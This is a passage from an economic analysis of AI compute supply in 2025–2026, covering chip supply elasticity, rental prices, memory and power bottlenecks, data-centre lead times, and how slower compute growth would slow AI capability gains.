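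Core Scientific's share of the world's AI capacity is small. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, then the 20 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 needed up to 28 gigawatts. Core Scientific's 485 megawatts would be about 1.7% of that, and probably a smaller share by September 2026 because the total had grown. Since CoreWeave rents most of this capacity, adding Core Scientific's share to CoreWeave's would count many of the same machines twice.

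The world's AI compute tripled in 2025. At that pace, losing 1.7% of it would set the total back by about six days. Other former miners also have sites, so the combined effect could be several times larger. But even if former mines housed a tenth of all AI compute and those chips could not have gone anywhere else, losing them would set the total back by only about five weeks.

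## How much extra computing extra AI spending buys

If AI companies double their spending on chips, they get twice as many only if the industry can make twice as many at the same price. Otherwise, some of the extra money goes to higher prices. Chipmakers, memory makers and cloud companies earn more, and AI developers' compute grows by less than their spending.

### Price and quantity

Economists use the supply elasticity, e, to measure how easily suppliers can expand production. It is the percentage rise in quantity supplied when the price rises by 1%. If e is 0.5, a 10% price increase raises the number of chips supplied by about 5%.

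Spending is price times quantity, so their growth rates add up when we use logarithms:

rise in log spending = rise in log price + rise in log quantity

If the log of the price rises by 1, the log of quantity rises by e and the log of spending by 1 + e. The share of the rise in spending that becomes extra compute, called the pass-through, is therefore:

pass-through = e / (1 + e)

The table applies this to a doubling of spending.

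| Supply elasticity | Pass-through | Quantity multiplied by | Price multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.26 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.68 | 1.19 |

Extra spending buys almost no extra computing from one week to the next, because the number of working accelerators is nearly fixed. The same increase in spending buys more over several months, if TSMC has spare capacity and memory is available, and more still over the years it takes to build factories and design better chips.

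The supply elasticity of AI chips is hard to measure directly. Better technology has lowered costs for years, so the price of a given amount of compute has fallen even as sales have soared. A simple comparison of price and quantity would therefore wrongly suggest that suppliers make more when they are paid less. To isolate the effect of spending, we would need to know what prices would have been without the AI boom. Profit margins, rental prices and shortages give some clues.

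### Who raised their prices in 2026

Nvidia doesn't seem to have raised its prices much relative to its costs. It reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, of 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Nvidia therefore charged $3.97 for every dollar of production cost, up about 6% from $3.76. Its quarterly revenue doubled over the same year to $115.8 billion.

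Rents rose much more. A one-year H100 rental contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent, reported that spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. From January to October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, citing figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

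The difference arises partly because Nvidia agrees on prices well before it delivers. A cloud company that ordered chips in 2025 could pay the old price and charge the new rent. In 2026 the cloud companies kept much of the gain from the shortage, and labs that needed more machines at short notice paid the higher rents. Labs with long fixed-price contracts were largely protected.

Rental prices are imperfect evidence because they vary with the provider, the length of the contract and whether the provider can interrupt the service. S&P Global Energy began publishing standardised daily prices at the end of the year for this reason. Advertised prices can also understate a shortage. SemiAnalysis notes that cloud companies rarely change the rates for machines they rent out by the hour, so a customer may see last month's price and find nothing available.

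High rents for AI chips don't always last. An index of H100 rents fell from $3.06 an hour in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*). Supply had caught up with the first rush of orders, and customers expected better chips. The 2026 shortage made even old chips more valuable. In October the head of Crusoe, which rents out accelerators, claimed that the A100 cost more to rent than it had in 2020 or 2021 (Ko, *AI 컴퓨팅 가격 예상보다 더 오른다*). Crusoe benefits if lenders believe this, but the rental data also show A100 rents rising in 2026.

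When the supply of chips can hardly grow, competition among buyers pushes up prices, as it has in China. American export rules ban sales of Nvidia's best chips there, so buyers depend on smugglers. A server with eight B300 chips cost about 4 million yuan in China in late 2025 and about 22 million ($3 million) a year later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026), which cites Reuters and resellers interviewed by the South China Morning Post. Similar servers sold for $770,000 to $1.2 million in the United States. Tighter enforcement also reduced the supply in China, so demand didn't cause the whole rise.

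In November the United States also stopped Chinese companies from renting the banned chips abroad. Some data centres in Southeast Asia then put their machines up for sale. Rental prices for B300 chips in the United States fell about 7% from their October level, so buyers outside China got cheaper compute without any additional chip production.

### Memory, packaging and TSMC

An AI accelerator needs a processor, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a packaging process that joins them on a single base. If any of these is scarce, it limits how many accelerators the industry can make, and extra spending mostly enriches the suppliers of that input.

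Memory was especially scarce in early 2026. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of ordinary memory were on track to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked chips of a similar kind, so making more of it leaves less capacity for ordinary memory, which AI servers also need. If memory output grew by 20% in a year when its price rose fivefold, the supply elasticity would be only about 0.1, and about 10% of the extra spending would have bought more memory. The 20% is illustrative, but any plausible figure would give an elasticity well below 1.

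Expensive memory also delayed some data centres. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or cancelled projects that no longer looked profitable. The rush to buy AI hardware therefore kept some compute off the market for a while.

Nvidia is starting to pass higher memory costs on to its customers. It absorbed them on existing orders, so it expects its margin to fall to 71% or 72% in the quarter to January 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It plans new prices for the following financial year. If costs caused the whole fall in the margin, they rose about 13% relative to prices. Nvidia would need to raise prices by only about 4% to reach the middle of its 72% to 73% target. Components account for a small part of what Nvidia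 charges, so even a large rise in memory prices has a modest effect on the price of an accelerator.

Packaging limited the supply of accelerators in 2023 and 2024. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity for the most advanced packaging in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. Nvidia has since signed up other packaging firms, including SPIL and Amkor, as well as new makers of substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit.

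Chip factories are harder to expand. SemiAnalysis lists TSMC's N3 process, one of the company's most advanced, among the main shortages. In January 2026, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year, 27% to 37% more than the roughly $41 billion it invested in 2025. The hyperscalers' capex was growing much faster. TSMC can also make more AI chips in its existing factories by making fewer phone chips, but phone makers can bid for the same capacity.

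TSMC and the memory makers have good reason to be careful about adding capacity, because they bear the cost of overbuilding for many years, and past memory booms have ended in gluts and heavy losses. Nvidia has tried to reduce this risk by committing to future purchases. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $390 billion in October, and multi-year memory contracts made up most of the latest increase. Nvidia has also said it may prepay suppliers or help them finance new capacity.

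About $203 billion of those commitments fall in Nvidia's next financial year. In the quarter to October, the goods Nvidia sold cost it about $29 billion to produce, or $117 billion at an annual rate. So Nvidia has already committed to spending about 1.7 times as much next year, though some of the increase will pay for more expensive memory rather than more memory. A promise of several years' orders gives suppliers a better reason to build factories than a sudden jump in prices, which could end before the factories open. Financing that makes those promises credible can therefore raise the elasticity itself.

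### The growth of total compute

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as ChatGPT set off a rush of orders and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled. Supply could grow that fast partly because AI chips still used little of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity, and the industry now has much less room to repeat that growth.

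Growth of 2.5-fold roughly matches the combined trends in the hyperscalers' capex and in compute per dollar (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). We can't infer the elasticity from this, because each dollar might have bought even more compute if companies had spent less.

The evidence from 2026 is more informative. Rents for newer chips more than doubled, but Epoch AI saw no acceleration in sales of compute, which is what we would expect if suppliers can hardly respond to higher prices within a few months. Sales showed some signs of slowing, though the slowdown wasn't statistically significant and may have been a lull while customers waited for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips.

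More recent figures are stronger. Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter to October, its first full quarter of production shipments. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But making these chips takes months, so customers probably ordered many of them before rents had risen much.

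According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI uses Nvidia's revenue to estimate how many accelerators the company sold. If the prices in that calculation are too low, the estimate will be too high, and a price rise will look like extra compute.

To see how much the elasticity matters, suppose sales in 2026 follow the 2.5-fold trend. They would rise from 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 to 33 million, bringing the stock from 20 million to 53 million. Now suppose buyers had spent twice as much on chips in 2026.

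| Supply elasticity | Compute added in 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Gain over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42 million | 62 million | about 2 months |
| 3 | 56 million | 76 million | about 4 months |

Even this enormous increase in spending would have put the world's compute only a few months ahead. An elasticity of 0.5 is also more plausible than 3 for spending that arrives with little warning. If suppliers had known in 2022 that the spending was coming, they could have built more factories, and the gain in compute would have been larger.

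### The compute crunch

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand for AI services was growing much faster than the capacity to provide them. It measured both in tokens, the pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that language models read and write. Capacity for a model of fixed size was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand at current prices seemed to be growing about tenfold a year.

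To estimate capacity, Epoch AI calculated how fast two types of recent Nvidia chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI compute, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. It lowered its first estimates after 111 real tests of a nearly identical model showed they were too optimistic. The chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second if users sent short requests, but only 500 million if each request contained 128,000 tokens. Coding agents often need long requests because they read many files before they write anything.

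The estimate of demand is much rougher. Part of it assumes that every software engineer who uses AI daily will use as much as heavy users at Apple and Meta, which gives 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The tenfold growth figure is based on the number of tokens Google and other companies have processed. Those companies had enough chips to do this, so the growth doesn't by itself show that demand exceeded supply. They may have managed it by serving smaller models or running models more efficiently.

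If demand did grow tenfold and capacity 3.4-fold, prices would have to rise until customers wanted only about a third of what they would have bought at the old price. If each 1% price increase cuts use by 1%, prices would nearly triple each year. In 2026, H200 rents came close to that, rising 2.6-fold by October, but H100 rents rose only 1.35-fold. So there was a shortage in 2026, but probably either the gap was smaller than the two growth rates imply or customers cut their use by more than 1% for each 1% price increase.

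Better software and faster memory help too. By November, Epoch AI found that capacity for the kind of work coding agents do had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute had grown 2.6-fold. These improvements don't depend on new factories, so they can relieve a shortage even when suppliers can't expand. But if AI becomes cheaper to run, customers may use so much more of it that the shortage continues.

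A chip shortage can slow training even though it raises AI companies' revenue. When customers will pay more for each available chip, a lab gives up more income by reserving chips for research. Anthropic has already reduced some customers' usage limits at busy times.

### New chips and faster designs

Over several years, high prices encourage companies to find alternatives to Nvidia. Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic uses a campus in Indiana where Amazon's Trainium chips supplied about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom reported $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue in one quarter of 2026, 221% more than a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). Broadcom has also begun shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3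 Results*.

Competition can reduce prices before a customer switches. SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI saved about 30% on all its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs. At 30% lower prices, the same budget would buy about 43% more compute.

But TPUs and Trainium chips also need TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory. If those are the limits, a new design can't add much to the world's compute unless it gets more computation from the same factory capacity and memory. Otherwise, it mostly changes who earns the profit and who gets the chips.

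Better designs get more computing power from the same materials. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but those chips provided twice as much compute, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. Nvidia has also sped up its releases, promising in 2024 to bring out a new generation of data-centre chips every year instead of every two. Its rapidly growing AI sales helped it afford the faster schedule.

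Production may also get cheaper with experience. In many industries, the cost of a unit falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total past output doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. If that percentage were 20% for AI compute, the tripling of the stock in 2025 would have cut costs by about 30%. That is close to the actual improvement, but the extra production may not have caused it, because costs would also have fallen if researchers had kept making better chips at their usual pace. Chipmakers had also gained experience from making billions of phone and computer chips, so AI orders less than tripled their total experience.

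AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI, compared with 49% a year during the AI boom since 2023. If they would otherwise have kept improving at 30%, the boom in demand added about 15% more compute per dollar each year. This rough estimate may be too high, because the two figures cover different sets of chips and the boom is only a few years old.

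Some of the alternatives to Nvidia's chips also predate the boom. Google began using TPUs in its data centres in 2015, and Amazon had its own AI chips by 2019. AI demand after ChatGPT gave both companies a much stronger reason to expand these projects and sell the chips' capacity to others.

### One lab and the whole industry

A single lab's computing power can grow much faster than the industry's because the lab can outbid other users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only about 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Many of the other chips were used to recommend posts and adverts, run smaller companies' models or do scientific work.

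Suppose the world's supply of compute is fixed, all of it is for rent at one price, and a lab doubles its budget while everyone else's stays the same. The price rises in proportion to total spending. A lab that started with 10% of the compute pays 10% more per chip, so it gets 2 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 1.82 times as much compute as before.

| Lab's share of compute at the start | Lab's compute multiplied by | Everyone else's compute multiplied by |
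|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.82 | 0.91 |
| 25% | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 1.11 | 0.56 |

So even if the industry's elasticity is zero, most of a small lab's extra money buys compute. If several labs double their budgets at once, the table row for their combined share applies. But a lab can't bid for every chip, because other users own some and have signed multi-year contracts for others. According to SemiAnalysis, AI labs are also renewing their contracts for old H100s, so newcomers can't rent those chips. A lab that raises money unexpectedly may therefore have to compete for a small part of the stock and pay much more than the table implies.

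The data centres OpenAI uses drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.4-fold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth that year matched the growth of the industry, and a quarter came from taking a larger share of the world's compute.

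For this reason, a funding boom at the labs can speed up progress at the frontier even when chip factories are at full capacity. Other users, such as startups and universities, then get less compute and may be slower to develop ideas that the labs would later have adopted. But the largest labs can't keep growing this way once they use most of the world's compute. Epoch AI calculates that they could then keep quadrupling their compute only if capex more than doubled every year. Capex would have to rise even faster if the extra orders raised chip prices.

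### Researchers' pay

Labs also compete for researchers, who take years to train, so their number can't grow quickly. Most research spending pays salaries, and *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that when the US government spent more on research, a significant part of the extra money went into higher salaries. Estimates that ignored this could overstate the effectiveness of research funding by 30% to 50%. The higher salaries also made research more expensive for companies that received no government money.

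The same thing can happen in AI. If a lab pays 1,000 researchers $1 million each and has to double their pay to stop them leaving, it spends another $1 billion and gets no extra research, unless the higher pay makes them work harder. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers very large pay packages to join its new AI lab. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said these included signing bonuses of $100 million. At that year's prices, $100 million would have rented about 6,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

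When a researcher moves from OpenAI to Meta, OpenAI loses part of what Meta gains. The move could still speed up progress if the researcher gets more compute or spreads useful ideas, or slow it down by breaking up a good team. High pay also attracts people from other fields, such as physics and finance, some of whom can become productive within a year or two. So higher pay can increase the supply of researchers, but probably more slowly at the top, where labs compete for the few people who have trained the largest models.

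AI itself may ease the shortage of researchers. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers would pay, was doubling about every month by October 2026, according to Epoch AI. If those agents can do some of experienced researchers' work, labs will be less limited by how many researchers they can hire, but they will need even more chips.

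## How long spending takes to become usable computing

Lead time is the delay between a company's decision to spend more on compute and when it can use the new machines. Renting a few hundred chips can take days, while building a factory to make millions more takes years.

In September 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long a lab has to wait at different scales of investment.

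| What the lab needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

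The estimates come from individual cases. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because most of the equipment comes from one company, ASML, which delivers 12 to 18 months after an order. The factory then has to install the equipment and learn to make chips with few defects. The estimate for renting is out of date because spare capacity became scarce in 2026.

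A company can order chips while builders are still working on the site, so these lead times overlap and the longest one determines when the computing is ready to use. Large sites also open in stages. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 2 had no working chips in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents by October and 560,000 by April 2026. Epoch AI assumes that once a building has a roof, it takes about five more months to fit out the interior, install the machines and connect them.

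### Why longer waits might slow growth

Edelman and Ho argue that lead times will slow the growth of compute as labs get bigger. Nobody knows how much money a far larger AI system would make, so investors scale up in steps. After each step, they wait to see what the new compute earns before paying for more. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait.

Investors prefer to increase spending in steps rather than all at once. The second phase of xAI's first Colossus site needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, so a thousand times as much would cost about $10 trillion. An economic model called GATE implies that spending trillions at once would be worthwhile, but when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chipmakers didn't take the figure seriously.

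The claim that investors wait for results is weaker. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that labs often have to buy compute before they know how much their customers will want. Epoch AI found that lenders financed Anthropic's five data centres before construction began. The lenders behind Anthropic's TPU loan pay for each batch of machines whether or not the previous batch has made a profit.

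Edelman and Ho accept that investors might not always have to wait. Better benchmarks, for example, might show how much a model will earn before a lab deploys it. A company can also make up for a longer wait by expanding more at once. If each expansion takes two years instead of one, the company can still grow 2.2-fold a year by expanding 4.8-fold each time, though it loses more if demand is lower than expected.

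### Checking the arithmetic

Edelman and Ho illustrate their argument with OpenAI, which they thought had more than $15 billion of compute. Its spending on compute had grown from about $6 billion to $13 billion in a year, or 2.2-fold. If its stock of compute grew at that rate, the time needed to reach $1 trillion would be:

ln(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

Without longer lead times, OpenAI would reach $1 trillion around the start of 2031, close to the paper's date of 2030. The paper says longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. But going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases. If each adds one year of delay, OpenAI would get there 1.8 years later, in late 2032.

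Edelman and Ho say that the delays accumulate, but they give no formula. One rule that produces their date is that a 2.2-fold increase takes one year at the start, plus an extra year for each tenfold increase since then. The average 2.2-fold increase would then take about 1.9 years. OpenAI needs 5.3 of them, so it would take about 10 years and reach $1 trillion in late 2035.

| OpenAI's compute reaches | Years if lead times don't change | Years if each tenfold increase adds one year in total | Years if every step gets slower |
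|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| $160 billion | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

Which of the two rules applies depends on whether investors wait for one project's results before funding the next. If they don't wait, a company can start new projects every year, and a longer lead time delays each project but not the start of the next. If they do, each late project also delays the start of the next. The way lenders funded Anthropic suggests that the rule that gives the smaller delay was more accurate in 2026, though more cautious lenders could change that.

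Edelman and Ho first say that lead times rise by a year per tenfold increase, but near the end of their essay they say the rise might be "only" 4 months instead of 8. The rule that makes every step slower gives a date of about 2034 with 8 months and 2032 with 4. Their table fits a year better, since the lead time rises by about 1.2 years per tenfold increase between buying chips (about $170 million, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale) and building a new factory.

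### Growth since the forecast

OpenAI has grown faster since then. Its compute spending was due to roughly triple in 2026, compared with the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho used. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's available compute rose about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. But this faster growth is a weak test of the forecast, because OpenAI's suppliers must have started building much of that capacity before September 2025.

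Epoch AI found that the computing power of the largest data centre grew 3.3-fold a year after August 2024, doubling every seven months. Errors in its estimates of individual sites mean the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The largest site had the computing power of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 (Colossus 1) and 760,000 in May 2026 (Meta's Prometheus).

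Construction times don't seem to have risen by a year to match. The largest sites still go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Others take longer, and GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, which Edelman and Ho cite as a reason for doubt. They expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 Epoch AI expected it to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028.

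The record has since risen more slowly. In June 2026 Epoch AI predicted that no site would have much more computing power than Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents) until the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 was still the largest in early November. If Hyperion and two other huge sites open on time in late 2027 and early 2028, the record will return to roughly its old trend, though Epoch AI notes that future sites are more likely to open late than early. Labs can spread their work over several sites, so a lab's total compute may keep growing even when the record doesn't.

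OpenAI's own plans imply slower growth in its compute. It told investors it was planning for 30 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). Getting there from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would require 1.7-fold to 2-fold growth a year, whereas its power capacity had been tripling each year. If chips keep getting more efficient at the recent pace, OpenAI's compute would grow roughly 2.5-fold a year, down from about fourfold. OpenAI was promoting its lead over Anthropic, so it had little reason to understate its plans, though it could still raise them.

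Training runs could keep growing for a while even if total compute grew more slowly. Edelman and Ho thought labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two more years by devoting a larger share of their machines to training. OpenAI seems to have moved in the other direction, since research and training fell from more than half of its compute in 2024 to about half in 2025. It could still free up compute for a bigger run by doing fewer experiments, which used most of its research compute in 2024.

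### Waiting for electricity

Developers often have the money for a data centre before they can get power for it. Building the shell of an American data centre takes 18 to 24 months, but developers wait an average of four years between requesting a connection from a utility and receiving power, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months.

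Some sites open in under two years because their developers requested power long before they started building. Epoch AI counts from the first visible work on the land, so its figures leave out much of the earlier wait. Edelman and Ho point out that developers can also seek permits before they have funding. A lab that needs capacity quickly can then pay for a site that already has permits and a power connection. Anthropic is using several developers' sites, so it doesn't have to wait for one company to prepare them all.

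Many proposed sites will never get the power they ask for. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) predicts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 megawatts, and that half of those will reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be used. This estimate is probably too low, because it counts sites that fall short of their plans as using no power.

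Local opposition also causes delays. Mondaq reports that it delayed or blocked at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Texas and New York have since restricted new data centres statewide.

Oracle's Project Lighthouse in Wisconsin shows that a site can have money and buildings but no electricity. The campus needs 1.3 gigawatts, of which 902 megawatts would go to the computers. By September 2026 builders had enclosed two of its four data centres. But the local transmission company needs the state regulator's approval for a new high-voltage line. It applied in September 2025 and then filed 564 more documents changing the route and the costs, according to TechRadar's *Why Oracle’s 1.3GW Project Lighthouse may not see full power until 2029*. A year after the application, the regulator closed the case without a decision, and the company had to apply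 again.

Oracle had planned to open its Wisconsin site in the second half of 2027. Aterio, a data-centre research firm, thinks full power will arrive between August 2028 and April 2029, depending on how long the regulator takes, according to ServerNews' *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*. But The Business Times reports that Aterio considers the data centres increasingly unlikely to start operating before 2029. Oracle borrowed $38 billion for this site and another in Texas, and has to repay the debt about a year after that.

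In New Mexico, Oracle tried to avoid waiting for the grid. Its 2.45-gigawatt Project Jupiter, being developed for OpenAI, would make its own electricity with natural-gas fuel cells. But the fuel cells need an air-quality permit. In November the company building the power supply gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd rather than risk a refusal, according to *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* from Asianet Newsable. Work on the buildings has continued without the permit.

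In September Oracle also sent Jupiter's developer a legal notice to protect itself if the campus misses its planned opening in 2028. Oracle said that such notices don't in themselves establish a delay, but the meaning of this one is disputed (Asianet Newsable, *AI Data Center Delays Raise New Questions For ORCL, BE And APLD*). Some of the $18 billion of debt for the project has sold for about 80 cents on the dollar. Delays like these can make the next site harder to finance, because lenders who have lost money on one late project will want more interest on another.

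A late power connection leaves only part of the money idle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a gigawatt of server capacity costs $44 billion, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware. At those prices, Lighthouse would need about $27 billion of computing hardware and $13 billion of buildings and other equipment. Oracle could buy the hardware later or use it elsewhere, but it could not move the rest. One developer working for Anthropic pays 7.75% on its debt. At that rate, a year's delay would cost about $1 billion in interest on that $13 billion.

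Losing Lighthouse's capacity would have little effect on the world's total compute. If its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Lighthouse would hold about 1 million H100-equivalents. If the world's stock reaches 53 million at the end of 2026, as the recent trend implies, losing 1 million would set it back by about a week. By 2028 the stock should be larger and the setback shorter. However, OpenAI would lose a much larger share of its own compute, and a general power shortage would affect many sites at once.

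### When a cut in orders takes effect

Because of lead times, data centres keep opening after companies have stopped ordering new ones. Suppose a cloud company doubles its orders each year, from 300,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 600,000 in 2025 and 1.2 million in 2026. A third of each year's orders goes into nearly finished buildings and starts working one year later. Another third takes two years, and the rest goes to new sites and takes three.

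The company plans to keep doubling its orders, but in January 2027 its lenders become nervous, and it cuts orders to 600,000 a year, half the 2026 level. The table shows the results, in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Planned orders | Actual orders | New compute planned | New compute after the cut | Delay in total compute by year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | none |
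| 2028 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 4 months |
| 2029 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 11 months |
| 2030 | 19.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 20 months |

The cut has no effect on compute in 2027. In 2028 the company adds slightly more compute than it did the year before, even though it is ordering half as much as in 2026. The amount it adds each year doesn't fall until 2030. Someone watching only the working data centres would first notice a problem in 2028 and might blame an event from that year.

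Anthropic's TPU loan has a similar delay. Lenders had committed the full $34.5 billion by August 2026 but expected to have paid out only about $24 billion by summer 2027. If lenders became reluctant to make new loans in the meantime, that alone wouldn't stop the machines they had already agreed to fund.

Compute would fall behind sooner if the company also cancelled earlier orders or abandoned half-built sites. Cancelling is expensive when the company has signed contracts. A bankrupt company may have to cancel anyway, though another buyer might still take its chips.

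Recovery is also slow. If the cloud company returned to its original plan in January 2028, it would still add 600,000 fewer H100-equivalents than planned in each of the next three years because of the single year of smaller orders.

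## How slower growth in computing would slow capabilities

When compute grows more slowly, labs can't increase the size of their training runs as quickly, and they can test fewer ideas for making training more efficient. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) combines both effects into a rule that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

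The rule assumes that a shortage of compute, not of researchers, holds back new ideas. AI systems took on much more of the research in 2026, which may have weakened the link between compute and progress.

### From compute to time horizons

A lab can improve its models by training them with more compute or by using the compute better. If a new method gives the same result with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Efficiency multiplied by training compute is called effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute:

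Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and F is whatever function turns effective compute into a time horizon.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast efficiency improves, and E is the compute labs use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more. A larger β means that the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster as efficiency rises. The equation has no term for researchers, whether human or AI.

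Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If labs start expanding their experiments faster, the top of this fraction grows faster and algorithms improve more quickly. But the easy ideas then run out sooner, so the bottom grows faster as well. The growth rate settles when the top and bottom grow equally fast:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

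When compute grows as fast as it has recently, algorithms get halfway to this steady state within months. An earlier estimate for OpenAI puts λ/β at about 0.95, so in the long run algorithmic efficiency grows nearly as fast as experimental compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimate that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 0.454%. Doubling the horizon therefore takes about 4.6 times as much effective compute. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the pieces combine into:

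growth rate of Y = 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) × growth rate of compute

The multiplier is about 0.89. Horizon growth is proportional to compute growth whatever the multiplier's value, as long as it stays constant.

Halving the growth rate of compute has a much milder effect than halving compute itself. The table starts from Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5-fold growth in algorithmic efficiency.

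| | Yearly growth now | Yearly growth if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.0-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Effective compute | 17.5-fold | 4.2-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.7-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Time for the horizon to double | 6.4 months | 12.8 months |

The doubling time of 6.4 months is close to the seven months that METR measured for 2019 to 2025. This match doesn't confirm the model, because Whitfill and colleagues estimated the 3.5-fold figure from METR's data. That figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold a year.

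### The test on Llama and Qwen

The rule works only if the 0.454 figure stays about the same as models get larger. Compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and under the paper's equations that could happen only if the figure was constant.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained in almost the same way, so differences in their time horizons should come mostly from compute. The researchers estimated most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They also measured Llama's horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

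This gave them 30 data points covering a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute. They fitted a single slope to all of the points but let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. The slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation in horizons (R² of 0.906).

The horizons levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This may be partly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well, and the R² rose to 0.949. When they allowed the line to bend, the R² rose to 0.972, and the curve flattened as compute increased.

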